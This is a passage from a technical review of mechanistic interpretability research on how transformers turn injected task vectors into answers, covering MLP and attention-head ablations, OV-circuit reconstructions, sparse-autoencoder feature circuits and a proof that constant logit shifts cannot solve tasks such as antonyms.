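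Merullo and colleagues removed MLPs from the top of the network downwards. Removing 24 from BLOOM reduced accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the answer had to be capitalised, but by only 17 points when it could be copied. The same pattern appeared when the task was to name a country's capital city. When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, "Warsaw" reached the top of GPT-2 Medium's ranking of possible next words at layer 16 without "Poland" appearing first. They conclude that late MLPs supply words that are not in the prompt, while attention heads copy words that are.

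This difference could explain why, in Todd and colleagues' layer sweep of GPT-J, the depth of injection mattered less for tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. If such tasks need fewer of the MLPs, injecting the vector late, after some MLPs have run, should do less harm.

Removing the MLPs cannot show whether they look up an answer for each input or add the same vector whatever the input, because it removes both effects. Merullo and colleagues tested this for capitalisation by replacing the removed MLPs with one fixed vector. Removing the top third of the MLPs in GPT-2 Medium reduced accuracy from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the capitalising vector in their place raised it to 29.5%, while subtracting it gave 0%. A single vector therefore restored most of the lost accuracy without any of those MLPs responding to the colour. Capitalisation is a favourable case, however, because the model already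 has the word and only needs to change its form.

### Patching late MLPs between tasks

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) tested whether late MLP outputs represent the kind of answer or the particular answer. The prompts paired names with sports or foods, as in "Tim → basketball". Kim took the MLP output at the last position of a prompt about foods, put it into a prompt about sports, and added up the probabilities of 50 food words. The total rose in every trial. These MLPs were about 75% to 92% of the way through the network, much later than the best layers for injecting a task vector.

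To transfer a particular answer, Kim ran OPT 1.3B on a prompt where Tim played tennis and replaced the whole residual stream at layer 22 of 24, counting from 0, with the one from a prompt where he played basketball. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of cases. Kim concludes that late MLPs represent the type of task, and that specific pairs depend on the wider residual stream.

The result for foods fits a general push towards a category, but the total over 50 words cannot show whether the MLP output also favoured one particular food. Kim also did not test whether that output alone could transfer "basketball", because the second experiment patched the whole stream. With only one layer left to run, the stream should almost determine the next word, so 62% is surprisingly low. In eight of the 11 failures Kim examined, the model gave an answer from one of the other examples.

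The pairs also exist only in the prompt, so the model has to copy the answer instead of recalling it. If late MLPs matter mainly for recall, as the ablations suggest, these prompts are unlikely to reveal a lookup of stored facts.

### How much of the MLPs' work is nonlinear

A lookup that depends on both the task and the query needs the MLP's nonlinearity. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) measured how much language models rely on it by replacing one MLP at a time with the best-fitting linear map.

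Replacing the MLP in most layers of GPT-2 Medium caused only a small increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The smallest increase was 1.6%. The largest among the layers listed was 12.3%, in the last layer, which is one of those that Merullo and colleagues replaced. Other models depended more on the nonlinearity in some layers. In Pythia 2.8B, replacing the MLP in layer 0 raised perplexity by 513%, although replacing those in the middle layers again had little effect.

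The MLP layers could still perform lookups, because these figures average perplexity over ordinary text, where questions about capitals are rare. Balogh also found that a small share of cases accounts for most of the need for nonlinearity, and that which cases these are depends on the context. A list of words that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no predictive value in another (a correlation of 0.04). Recalling a capital could be one of the cases that need the nonlinearity. Repeating the replacement on prompts with an injected task vector would show whether the vector's effect depends on it.

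### Interventions after a task vector is injected

Merullo and colleagues moved the output of a late MLP, which had already processed both the task and the query. A task vector usually enters much earlier, and many MLPs can process it before the model produces an answer. It might make a late MLP push the output towards capitals in the same way for every country, or it might activate different neurons for different countries. Moving the late MLP's output can't distinguish these possibilities because it skips the step where they differ.

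Yang and colleagues came closer to testing that step by trying to reproduce the effect of a learned task vector from the responses of the later components. They passed the vector through the OV circuit of every later attention head, added up the results, and injected the sum at the original layer. This restored much of the gain in accuracy. A corresponding reconstruction from the MLPs restored much less, so they concluded that the vector works mainly through attention heads.

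The comparison is biased toward the heads if the MLP reconstruction also uses a single vector for all queries. An OV circuit is linear, so its response to the task vector is the same for every query, apart from scaling by the attention weight. If a neuron's response depends on both the task and the query, no single vector can reproduce it across queries. The MLP reconstruction would therefore be poor even if the MLPs looked up the answer. The sum of the head outputs also passes through every later MLP after injection, so its success does not show that the MLPs are unnecessary.

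A more direct test subtracts the vector from the input of each MLP but still lets it reach the attention heads. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does this with a vector that changes whether a model refuses requests, and reports a change of at least 45% in the average success rate. MLPs can therefore matter a great deal to how a model uses an injected vector, but this vector does not have to lead to a different fact for each query.

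Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, removed function vectors from the whole residual stream. In two models and on four word tasks, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. Subtracting it soon after the injection eliminated the task-specific effect, which survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. If the first few MLPs after the injection had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task or the answer, removing it should have mattered much less. Later layers therefore seem to depend on the vector itself, although the experiment does not distinguish between MLPs and attention heads. The subtraction could also disrupt the model, because if earlier layers had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the state in the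 opposite direction.

Intact MLPs are not enough to produce the answer in tasks that copy from the prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 2 2B on the pattern ABA, where the third item repeats the first. A function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, but switching off nine attention heads at the last position reduced it to 13%, with every MLP still working.

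## What the attention heads do

In the ABA test, the attention heads had to move the answer to the last position, because it was already in the prompt. A country's capital is not in the prompt, but the heads can still pass on the task vector and bring information about the country to the arrow, where the MLPs can process it. An injected vector can affect both processes through different parts of a head.

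### How the vector enters a head's output

Suppose that an experimenter adds $\theta$ to the state at the arrow, which is position $N$. Leaving normalisation aside, a later head receives $h_N + \theta$ at the arrow and the usual states at all earlier positions. Let $\alpha_j$ be the share of the arrow's attention that goes to position $j$ without the vector, and $\alpha'_j$ the share with it. The head's output at the arrow changes by

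$$a' - a = \underbrace{\alpha'_N\, W_{OV}\,\theta}_{\text{OV term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\le N} (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\, W_{OV}\, h_j}_{\text{QK term}} .$$

The OV term points in the direction $W_{OV}\theta$ for every query, and only its length varies, depending on the arrow token's attention weight on itself. It therefore cannot produce "Rome" for Italy and "Paris" for France on its own.

The QK term exists because the vector changes where the arrow attends. Before the softmax, the head's score for an earlier position $j$ changes by

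$$\Delta s_j = \frac{\theta^\top W_{QK}\, h_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The arrow's score for itself gains two further terms, since $\theta$ is part of both states that the head compares. Small changes in score can shift a lot of attention. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to "Italy", raising the score of "Italy" by 2 multiplies the ratio between them by about 7.4, which increases the share for "Italy" to 45%. The head then brings much more of the state at "Italy" to the arrow. If that state already contains "Rome", and the head's OV circuit extracts it, the vector has selected the answer without using an MLP at the arrow.

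The formula covers only the vector's direct effect. By layer 25, the state at the arrow also contains what earlier heads and MLPs added in response to $\theta$, which can vary by query. A head can pass on these changes through its OV circuit even if its attention pattern stays the same.

### Replacing the vector with its OV transformations

The sum of OV outputs that Yang and colleagues injected in place of a learned task vector is a test of the OV route:

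$$\theta_{OV} = \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell}\sum_k W_{OV}^{\ell' k}\,\theta .$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, with the vector injected at the middle layer, this sum covers about 500 heads. The sum was scaled to the length of $\theta$ before being injected. $\theta$ was also added to the final hidden state, to restore the part that normally reaches the unembedding through the residual stream. Leaving out this addition made practically no difference to accuracy, so the direct path to the unembedding does not explain why the sum restored much of the gain.

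The sum did not have this effect in every model. The table sets this result beside another finding from the same experiments, which concerns the layers where the most important heads are:

| Model | OV sum restores the effect | Important heads also cluster near the output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Yes | No |
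| Yi 34B | Yes | No |
| Llama 2 13B | No | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | No | Yes |
| Llama 2 7B | No | No |

Even where it works, the sum poorly approximates the heads' actual output. It omits the attention weights $\alpha'_N$, so a head that puts almost no attention on the arrow counts as much as one that attends mainly to it. It also moves the last layers' contributions back to the middle of the network, where later heads transform them again. The experiment shows that $\theta_{OV}$ is an effective task vector in five of the eight models. It does not explain how the model turns $\theta_{OV}$ into an answer, which was also the open question for $\theta$.

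Yang and colleagues also tried adding each layer's part of the sum at that layer, which is closer to the real computation, but accuracy was lower. They attribute this to differences in scale between layers, which make it hard to choose the right length for each added vector. They may be right, but if the sum worked because it reproduced the heads' contributions, we would expect the more faithful version to work at least as well.

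The MLP reconstruction does use one vector for all queries, which biases the comparison towards the heads. It is

$$\theta_{MLP} = \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell'}(\theta),$$

so each MLP receives the vector alone, and a neuron that needs both the task and the country stays inactive. This may be why Yang and colleagues found no further gain when they injected both sums together.

The paper attributes the remaining gap between the OV sum and the original vector to the transformer's nonlinearities and to side effects of the injected sum, for example on attention weights, and not to the MLPs. But much of a transformer's nonlinearity is in its MLPs, so the MLPs could still contribute to the gap.

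### Removing the most important heads

Ablation avoids the artificial sum. With the vector in place, Yang and colleagues gave each later head a saliency score,

$$S_{\ell k} = |a'_{\ell k}| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial a'_{\ell k}}\right| ,$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct answer. The score estimates how much that probability depends on the head's output. They called the top 10% key heads, which makes about 50 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and set their outputs to zero. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed 10% of the heads at random. This happened in all eight models, including the three where the OV sum had failed, so it is the more robust of the two results.

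In all eight models, most key heads are in the layers directly after the injection. Five of the models also have a second group in the last layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early group brings the vector into the computation and the late group builds the vector's effects into the output.

Key heads also attend less to the first token and more to the end of the prompt than randomly chosen heads do. The randomly chosen heads put most of their attention on the first token, a common pattern called an attention sink, in which a head typically contributes little. To check that the result did not depend on one film review, Yang and colleagues divided every prompt in the SST-2 test set into eight equal parts. The key heads' attention was concentrated in the last part.

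The vector is at the last position, so attention to the last eighth of the prompt fits the OV route, which needs that position to attend to itself. But the last eighth can include other tokens. In a 24-token prompt it covers three, which might be the final word of the review, "Sentiment" and a colon, so some of this attention could go to the review. The averages also don't show whether the heads attended to the same places before the injection, which we would need to know to measure the QK term.

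The random heads are a weak control for the ablation. If most of them are attention sinks, removing them should do little harm whether or not a vector is present. Heads with equally large outputs but low saliency would make a fairer comparison.

Saliency scores are also hard to interpret because they measure how much a head matters for the answer, not how much it responds to the vector. A head that copies "Italy" to the arrow gets a high score if the answer depends on the country, even if $\theta$ has no effect on that head. Removing it leaves the later MLPs with the task but no country. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the vector's effect depends on these heads, but they may not be the ones that process the vector.

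We could separate the two roles by subtracting only the OV term, $\alpha'_N W_{OV}\theta$, from each key head's output. If accuracy stayed high, the key heads would matter mainly for the information they bring from the query.

### Heads that carry, MLPs that recall

Yang and colleagues conclude that task vectors work mainly through the OV circuits of attention heads. Merullo and colleagues' ablations suggest that late MLPs supply words that are not in the prompt. The two findings are compatible if heads and MLPs carry out successive steps of the same computation.

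For "Italy →", heads soon after the injection might bring information about Italy to the arrow and write a transformed copy of the task vector there. Later MLPs would receive both and raise the score of "Rome". Removing either the heads or the MLPs would ruin the answer because it depends on both, so we could learn little from the size of each drop in performance about how the work divides between them.

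The OV sum also fits this account, because it passes through the MLPs after injection. Ablating the later MLPs while injecting the sum would test whether its effect still depends on them. If the sum then failed on the capitals task, that would mean that the OV circuits prepare the vector for the MLPs but don't supply the answer.

The balance probably differs between tasks. In the four classification tasks, the OV circuits can turn the vector towards the labels while other heads add the model's classification of the text, and the model doesn't need to recall a separate fact for each query. The capitals task does require such recall, so accuracy with the OV sum on that task alone would be more informative than an average over all seven datasets.

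Heads can also do some of the recall, as does one that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In the equation above, such a head contributes through $W_{OV} h_j$, where $j$ is the position of the country. A task vector could increase this contribution through the QK circuit by making the arrow attend more to the country. This is the only way attention alone could make the vector's direct effect favor a different answer for each query, and the OV sum leaves it out.

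### Freezing where the heads attend

*What Drives Representation Steering?* measures the QK route directly, again with refusal vectors. The experiment records all attention patterns in a run without the vector and imposes them on a run with it, so the vector can change what the heads write but not where they attend. Across three models, fixing the patterns this way reduced the vector's effect by less than 9% on average. Removing the vector's direct contribution to what the heads write reduced the effect by 47%, about as much as removing the vector from the MLPs' inputs.

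The same study projected $W_{OV}\theta$ onto the vocabulary for individual heads. The top 20 tokens for several heads included words related to the behaviour, even for some vectors whose own projections looked meaningless. This supports the idea that OV circuits can turn a vector towards relevant words, although the study shows only a selection of those 20 tokens.

The small role of attention patterns may not carry over to task vectors, because this study adds its vector at every position and not just the last. Attention weights sum to 1, so the head's output becomes

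$$\sum_j \alpha'_j\, W_{OV}(h_j + \theta) = \sum_j \alpha'_j\, W_{OV}\, h_j + W_{OV}\,\theta ,$$

again leaving normalisation aside. The head adds $W_{OV}\theta$ in full wherever it attends, and freezing its pattern cannot reduce that contribution. With a task vector at the arrow alone, the contribution is $\alpha'_N W_{OV}\theta$, which is small whenever the arrow attends mostly to other tokens.

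A vector injected at every position also has fewer ways to redirect attention than one injected only at the arrow. It adds the terms $h_N^\top W_{QK}\theta$ and $\theta^\top W_{QK}\theta$ equally to the scores of all positions, so they cancel in the softmax. A vector injected only at the arrow adds these terms only to the arrow's score for itself, which can draw attention towards the arrow and away from the country.

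To produce the right answer, a capitals vector must also be combined with information about the country in the prompt. Freezing the attention patterns at their usual values while injecting the vector would show whether they have to change for that information to reach the arrow. If the model still named the right capitals, the usual patterns would be bringing enough information to the arrow, and the vector could combine with it mainly in the MLPs.

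### Vectors that bypass attention

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems, rewarding correct final answers. They added each vector at every token. A vector added at the output of the penultimate layer passes through only one more layer, so they could follow it through that layer's attention and MLP.

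When they moved this vector past the attention heads and added it just before the last MLP, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also trained new vectors for that later position. The table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for vectors trained at three points:

| Model | No vector | Before the last attention heads | Before the last MLP | After the last MLP |
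|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7% | 20.1% | 19.9% | 14.7% |

A vector that skipped the last attention heads worked as well as one that passed through them, but skipping the last MLP as well made it clearly worse. The formula for a vector at every position helps explain why skipping attention does no harm. If attention patterns stay the same, the heads only add a fixed vector, which training can build into the new vector from the start.

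Sinii and colleagues also added the original vector to the input of one projection in one head at a time. In Qwen, changing only the inputs that determine where a head attends had little effect, but adding the vector to the value input of a single head closed the gap to the full result. In Llama, no single head did so, which suggests that several contribute together. These tests could miss an effect that requires several heads to change their attention at once, but the success of the retrained vectors makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

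These vectors have a simpler effect than a capitals vector because they don't have to make the model retrieve a particular fact. The vector after Qwen's last MLP mainly promotes "To" as the first word of the answer, and adding "To" to the prompt recovered about 75% of the vector's gain. The vector before the last attention heads also promotes words that continue the working, such as "calculations" instead of "solution".

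How much a task vector depends on later attention heads also varies with the layer where it is injected. A vector injected in the middle of the network still has many layers of heads ahead of it, and the heads that Yang and colleagues found most important come directly after the injection. A vector injected in the penultimate layer skips nearly all of those heads. It can act without further help from attention because earlier heads have already brought most of the information about the problem to the current token.

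## Sparse features that carry out the task

Tracing the readout through attention heads and neurons is difficult because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe the same activations with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give both the same form:

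$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, which is often 32 times as long as $h$ and almost entirely zeros. Each feature has a direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce $h$. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it replaces the MLP's keys and values with a larger, more sparsely active set. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

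### Reducing a task vector to a few features

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied both tools to 23 tasks in Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model. Most of the tasks come from Todd and colleagues' datasets, and three involve picking an item from a list of four. They used mean arrow states as task vectors and injected them at layer 12, where the vectors worked best.

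A sparse autoencoder represented each task vector with more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vectors worked noticeably less well than the originals. This is partly because the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states, whereas a task vector is an average of many.

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore started from the autoencoder's $z$ and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

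$$-\log p\big(y \mid x,\ W_{dec}\,z\big) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $x$ is a query without examples, $y$ is its answer, and the rebuilt vector enters at the arrow. The second term pushes unneeded features to zero. They call this task vector cleaning. It used 24 query–answer pairs for training and 24 for evaluation, and removed about 70% of the active features in Gemma 1 2B with little loss of effect. In Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2, the reduction was of a similar order.

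Cleaning resembles training a learned task vector, and the cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals. Cleaning therefore selects the features that help most with the answer, which may not be the ones that contributed most to the original vector's effect.

### Execution features and detection features

Many of the remaining features are active in ordinary text just before a word that completes the task. One antonym feature is active on "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold". A feature for translation into English is active just before the bracketed translation in "joie de vivre (joy of life)". Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. Cleaning did not use such texts, so the features' activity on them is independent evidence that the features are related to the tasks.

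They found a second group, which they call task-detection features, when they searched the network for features that affect the answer. These are active on the word that completes a task. In a prompt with examples, this is the output of each pair, such as "Paris" in "France → Paris". The table shows how each group's total activation was distributed over the tokens of such prompts:

| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
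|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output of an example | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input of an example | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| New line | 0.54% | 0.01% |

The division between execution and detection features is partly a result of the method, because the execution features come from vectors recorded at arrow tokens, while Kharlapenko and colleagues selected the detection features by their effect at output tokens. But the method does not guarantee that either group will be almost inactive on other tokens.

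When added one at a time to prompts without examples, most execution features lowered the loss on only one task. The exceptions affected related tasks. The translation tasks share a generic translation feature, so a further feature has to specify the language. The test for detection features added each one at the output of a made-up example in the prompt. Detection features worked best in layers 10 and 11, just before the best layer for execution features, and were also mostly specific to one task.

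The specificity looks clearer in these results than it is in the raw data. Kharlapenko and colleagues rescaled the scores for each task so that the best feature got the maximum score however little it helped, and they set scores below 0.2 to zero. They also subtracted execution features at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples. The resulting drops in accuracy were much less specific, and features unrelated to a task often lowered accuracy on it too.

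Steering also doesn't show how an execution feature helps, because the measure is the average loss over 32 pairs. A feature that made every capital more likely would lower the loss on the capitals task even if it didn't help the model choose between Rome and Paris. One feature's label, "prediction of city/country", would fit a feature of this kind.

### From examples to execution features

To test whether the detection and execution features are connected, Kharlapenko and colleagues paired the strongest detection feature for each task with the strongest execution feature. When they removed the detection feature's direction while holding attention patterns fixed, the execution feature became much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

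Since the attention patterns were fixed, the effect must have come from what the heads carried to the arrow, along with any processing by MLPs. In one circuit for antonyms, for example, a detection feature at the output token feeds a single feature of the attention output, which then feeds execution features in a transcoder and the residual stream at the arrow.

In Hendel and colleagues' terms, this route belongs to the learning step. A task vector injected into a prompt without examples supplies the execution features directly, so the detection features play no part in the readout. The name "execution feature" may overstate what these features do, since they are components of the task vector that the later layers still have to turn into an answer.

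### How much of the circuit reaches the answer

Kharlapenko and colleagues searched for circuits only in layers 10 to 17, the last eight. Each node of a circuit is one feature on one type of token. They estimated each node's effect from gradients, kept the nodes with the largest effects and set the rest to zero. If $m$ measures performance, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

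where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is a circuit with no nodes. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model.

Circuits of 500 nodes scored 0.6 on average. When the ablation covered only layers 11 and 12, circuits of about 10 to 60 nodes reached the same score. Removing a task's most important nodes until its score fell to 0.3 did little damage to most other tasks. But impairing a task badly took several hundred removals, which suggests that many features have overlapping functions.

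None of these numbers measures the path from an execution feature to the output word. The 0.6 applies to all the nodes together, including those that recognise the task from the examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that they do not examine the later attention and MLP layers in depth, and their diagram of the antonym circuit connects the execution features to the answer with just an arrow. These features are some of the inputs to the readout, but the steps that turn them into an answer remain unexplained.

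### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trace a computation through to the output. They study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. In this kind of transcoder, a feature that reads the input of one MLP can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. For each prompt, they build an attribution graph by computing how strongly each active feature drives later features and the answer, pruning the weak links and grouping features with related meanings.

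In one example, the model has to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The graphs contain separate groups of features for the operation (antonym), the operand (small) and the language. Of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 are active on all three prompts. Lindsey and colleagues swapped one group at a time and left the words of the prompt unchanged:

| Swapped | Position of the features | Replacement | Answer after the swap |
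|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | Synonym features | A synonym of "small" |
| Operand | The word "small", early layers | Features for "hot" | The opposite of "hot" |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in that language |

The replacement features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts, but the model answered in the language of the prompt it was given. The same antonym features can therefore contribute to different answers, depending on the operand.

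Lindsey and colleagues liken the antonym and synonym features to function vectors. The features resemble them closely, since they select an operation and are in the middle layers at the last token, where researchers inject task vectors. Although the two operations have opposite results, their features do not point in opposite directions. Even the most opposed pair of output directions has only a slightly negative inner product.

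However, the swap began to work only when the synonym features were set to about four times their activation on a real synonym prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues used six times, a strength they call unnatural. One explanation is that the word "opposite" was still in the prompt and kept supplying the antonym operation through features outside the group. Another is that the synonym features represent only part of the synonym operation.

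### How the antonym features find the opposite

The attribution graph could not explain how the antonym features turn "small" into "large". It treats attention patterns as fixed, and the antonym features seem to act by changing those patterns. Lindsey and colleagues present this as a weakness of their method.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. If the state at the last token is roughly a sum of features $\sum_i a_i v_i$, and the state at an earlier token is $\sum_j b_j v_j$, then the score that decides how much the last token attends to the earlier one splits into pairs:

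$$s \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j ,$$

apart from bias and error terms. Each pair combines one feature from each token and contributes only when both are active.

For the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads mediates the step from "small" features to "large" features. "Opposite" features at the last token help determine where these heads attend. When they inhibited the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and started giving "petit" itself or synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features at the attended token had a similar but smaller effect.

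This is an example of the QK route from the equation for an attention head. The operation features direct attention to the adjective, and the heads output a changed version of it. This route mattered little for refusal vectors, so its importance may depend on the task. The antonym result comes from a prompt that states the operation in words, and it is not yet known whether an injected antonym vector acts through the same heads.

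### A category and a particular answer

Another example from Lindsey and colleagues is closer to the country-to-capital task. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, the word "capital" activates a group of features labelled "say a capital", while "Dallas" activates features for Texas. Both groups help activate features labelled "say Austin", and both also directly raise the logit for "Austin".

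Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model produce words that are not capitals. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features made it name capitals of other states and left the "say a capital" features mostly unaffected. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

The graph combines a general push towards capitals with a step that needs information about the state. A task vector for capitals might supply a similar push, while attention brings in information about the country. If so, a projection could favour capitals even when further computation depends on the query.

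Hanna and colleagues reproduced the California swap in Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The swap again pushed activations far outside their normal range. When they suppressed features for Spanish in a separate test, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English, still writing about basketball.

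### What the features leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. The swaps therefore show that a model can represent operation and operand separately, but not how often it does.

Reconstruction error is a particular problem for studying the readout because it can be largest in the layers where the readout happens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, on its task prompts, residual-stream autoencoders left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Attribution graphs include the unexplained part as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

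A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model whose true computation was known, that cross-layer transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encourage this. In the Dallas example, the swap supports the intermediate step through Texas, but the graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", which could be artefacts of this replacement.

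In a joint review from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem with addition. Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, while transcoders represent the same computation as a table of separate cases. A single linear map from countries to capitals could likewise appear as a separate feature for each country. It is therefore hard to distinguish a linear map from a nonlinear lookup using attribution graphs, especially since each graph describes only one prompt.

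The features' labels are also uncertain. Kharlapenko and colleagues show the top examples for their most interpretable features, but these examples are little help in determining what a feature does when it is only weakly active. A feature that correlates with part of a task may also contribute little to performance. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, three to five features typically correlated strongly with parts of the task, but setting them to zero hardly reduced accuracy.

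Learned features may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons can give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a contrasting result in which about 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. If Arora, Wu and colleagues' finding holds for task vectors, researchers could trace the readout through the model's own neurons and avoid the autoencoders' reconstruction error.

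### Removing one feature in many contexts

A feature's label describes when it is active, but its effect on the output could still differ from one prompt to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B with three types of autoencoder at layer 12. They removed one feature $j$ from the reconstructed state in many contexts $c$ and recorded the change in the logits:

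$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(D(z^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z^{(c)})\big).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $e_j$ selects feature $j$, and $\phi$ is the rest of the model. Both terms use the reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the feature. If a feature always promoted the same words, the changes it causes would all lie along one direction.

Hoang and colleagues compared features for operations on the prompt with features for stored facts. The operations included copying the word that followed an earlier sequence and completing a rule about made-up words, such as "every storpist is a stopin". The stored facts were which country each city is in. Another task, translation from examples, combined both. Depending on the task and autoencoder, they found between 4 and 78 features for the in-context tasks and between 2,828 and 12,900 for the facts about cities.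 They selected features differently for the two groups, so the counts are not directly comparable.

Few features of either kind had effects along a single direction. Features for operations mostly had diffuse effects, which no small set of directions described well. Features for facts more often had structured effects, but these usually covered several directions. Hoang and colleagues point out that we would expect diffuse effects from a feature that supports copying, because the word to be copied changes with the prompt.

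The result is evidence that these features do not produce a constant shift, but variation alone does not show that each change favours the right answer. Another limitation is that the copying and rule tasks have their answers in the prompt, where attention heads can retrieve them. Repeating the test with the execution features for capitals would show whether removing one lowers the score of "Rome" for Italy and "Paris" for France, or lowers the scores of all capitals by similar amounts in both cases.

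## Whether the readout depends on the query

The effects of a sparse feature vary from prompt to prompt, but those of a task vector may not need to vary for the model to answer correctly. Some tasks can be performed by changing the logits by the same amounts on every query. Other tasks can't be performed this way, so a vector that performs them must trigger a computation that uses the query.

### What a constant shift can do

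Suppose that an experimenter adds $\theta$ after the last layer, just before the unembedding. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the logits become

$$z(x;\theta) = W_U\big(h_L(x) + \theta\big) = z(x) + W_U\theta .$$

The second term does not contain $x$, so this is a constant shift. In the earlier example of the capitals, a vector that adds 5 to every capital has this effect:

| Query | Logits without the vector | Logits with the vector |
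|---|---|---|
| France | France 9, Paris 6, Rome 3 | Paris 11, France 9, Rome 8 |
| Italy | Italy 9, Rome 6, Paris 3 | Rome 11, Italy 9, Paris 8 |

Antonyms are different because the same logit shift may not work for every query. Suppose that without the vector, the model tends to repeat its input, so the query "hot" gives logits of 9 for "hot" and 6 for "cold", and the query "cold" gives 9 for "cold" and 6 for "hot". Let $c_w$ be the amount that the vector adds to the logit of word $w$ on every query. The first query needs $c_{\text{cold}} - c_{\text{hot}} > 3$, and the second needs $c_{\text{hot}} - c_{\text{cold}} > 3$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 6$, so no constant shift can correct both answers.

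The same reasoning gives a condition for any task. Take some queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with different correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and compare each query's own answer with the next query's answer. A constant shift can be right on all of them only if

$$\sum_i z_{y_i}(x_i) > \sum_i z_{y_{i+1}}(x_i), \qquad y_{n+1} = y_1 ,$$

where $z_w(x)$ is the logit of word $w$ without the vector. The shifts cancel because every answer appears once on each side. If the condition holds for every such group of queries, then some constant shift gets the whole task right. For France and Italy the two sums are 12 and 6, and for "hot" and "cold" they are 12 and 18. Since the condition involves only the bare logits, researchers could check it without injecting anything.

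The final normalisation does not solve the problem with antonyms, because it divides all of a query's logits by the same positive number (some models also add a small fixed bias). The division changes the gaps between the words' logits but not their order.

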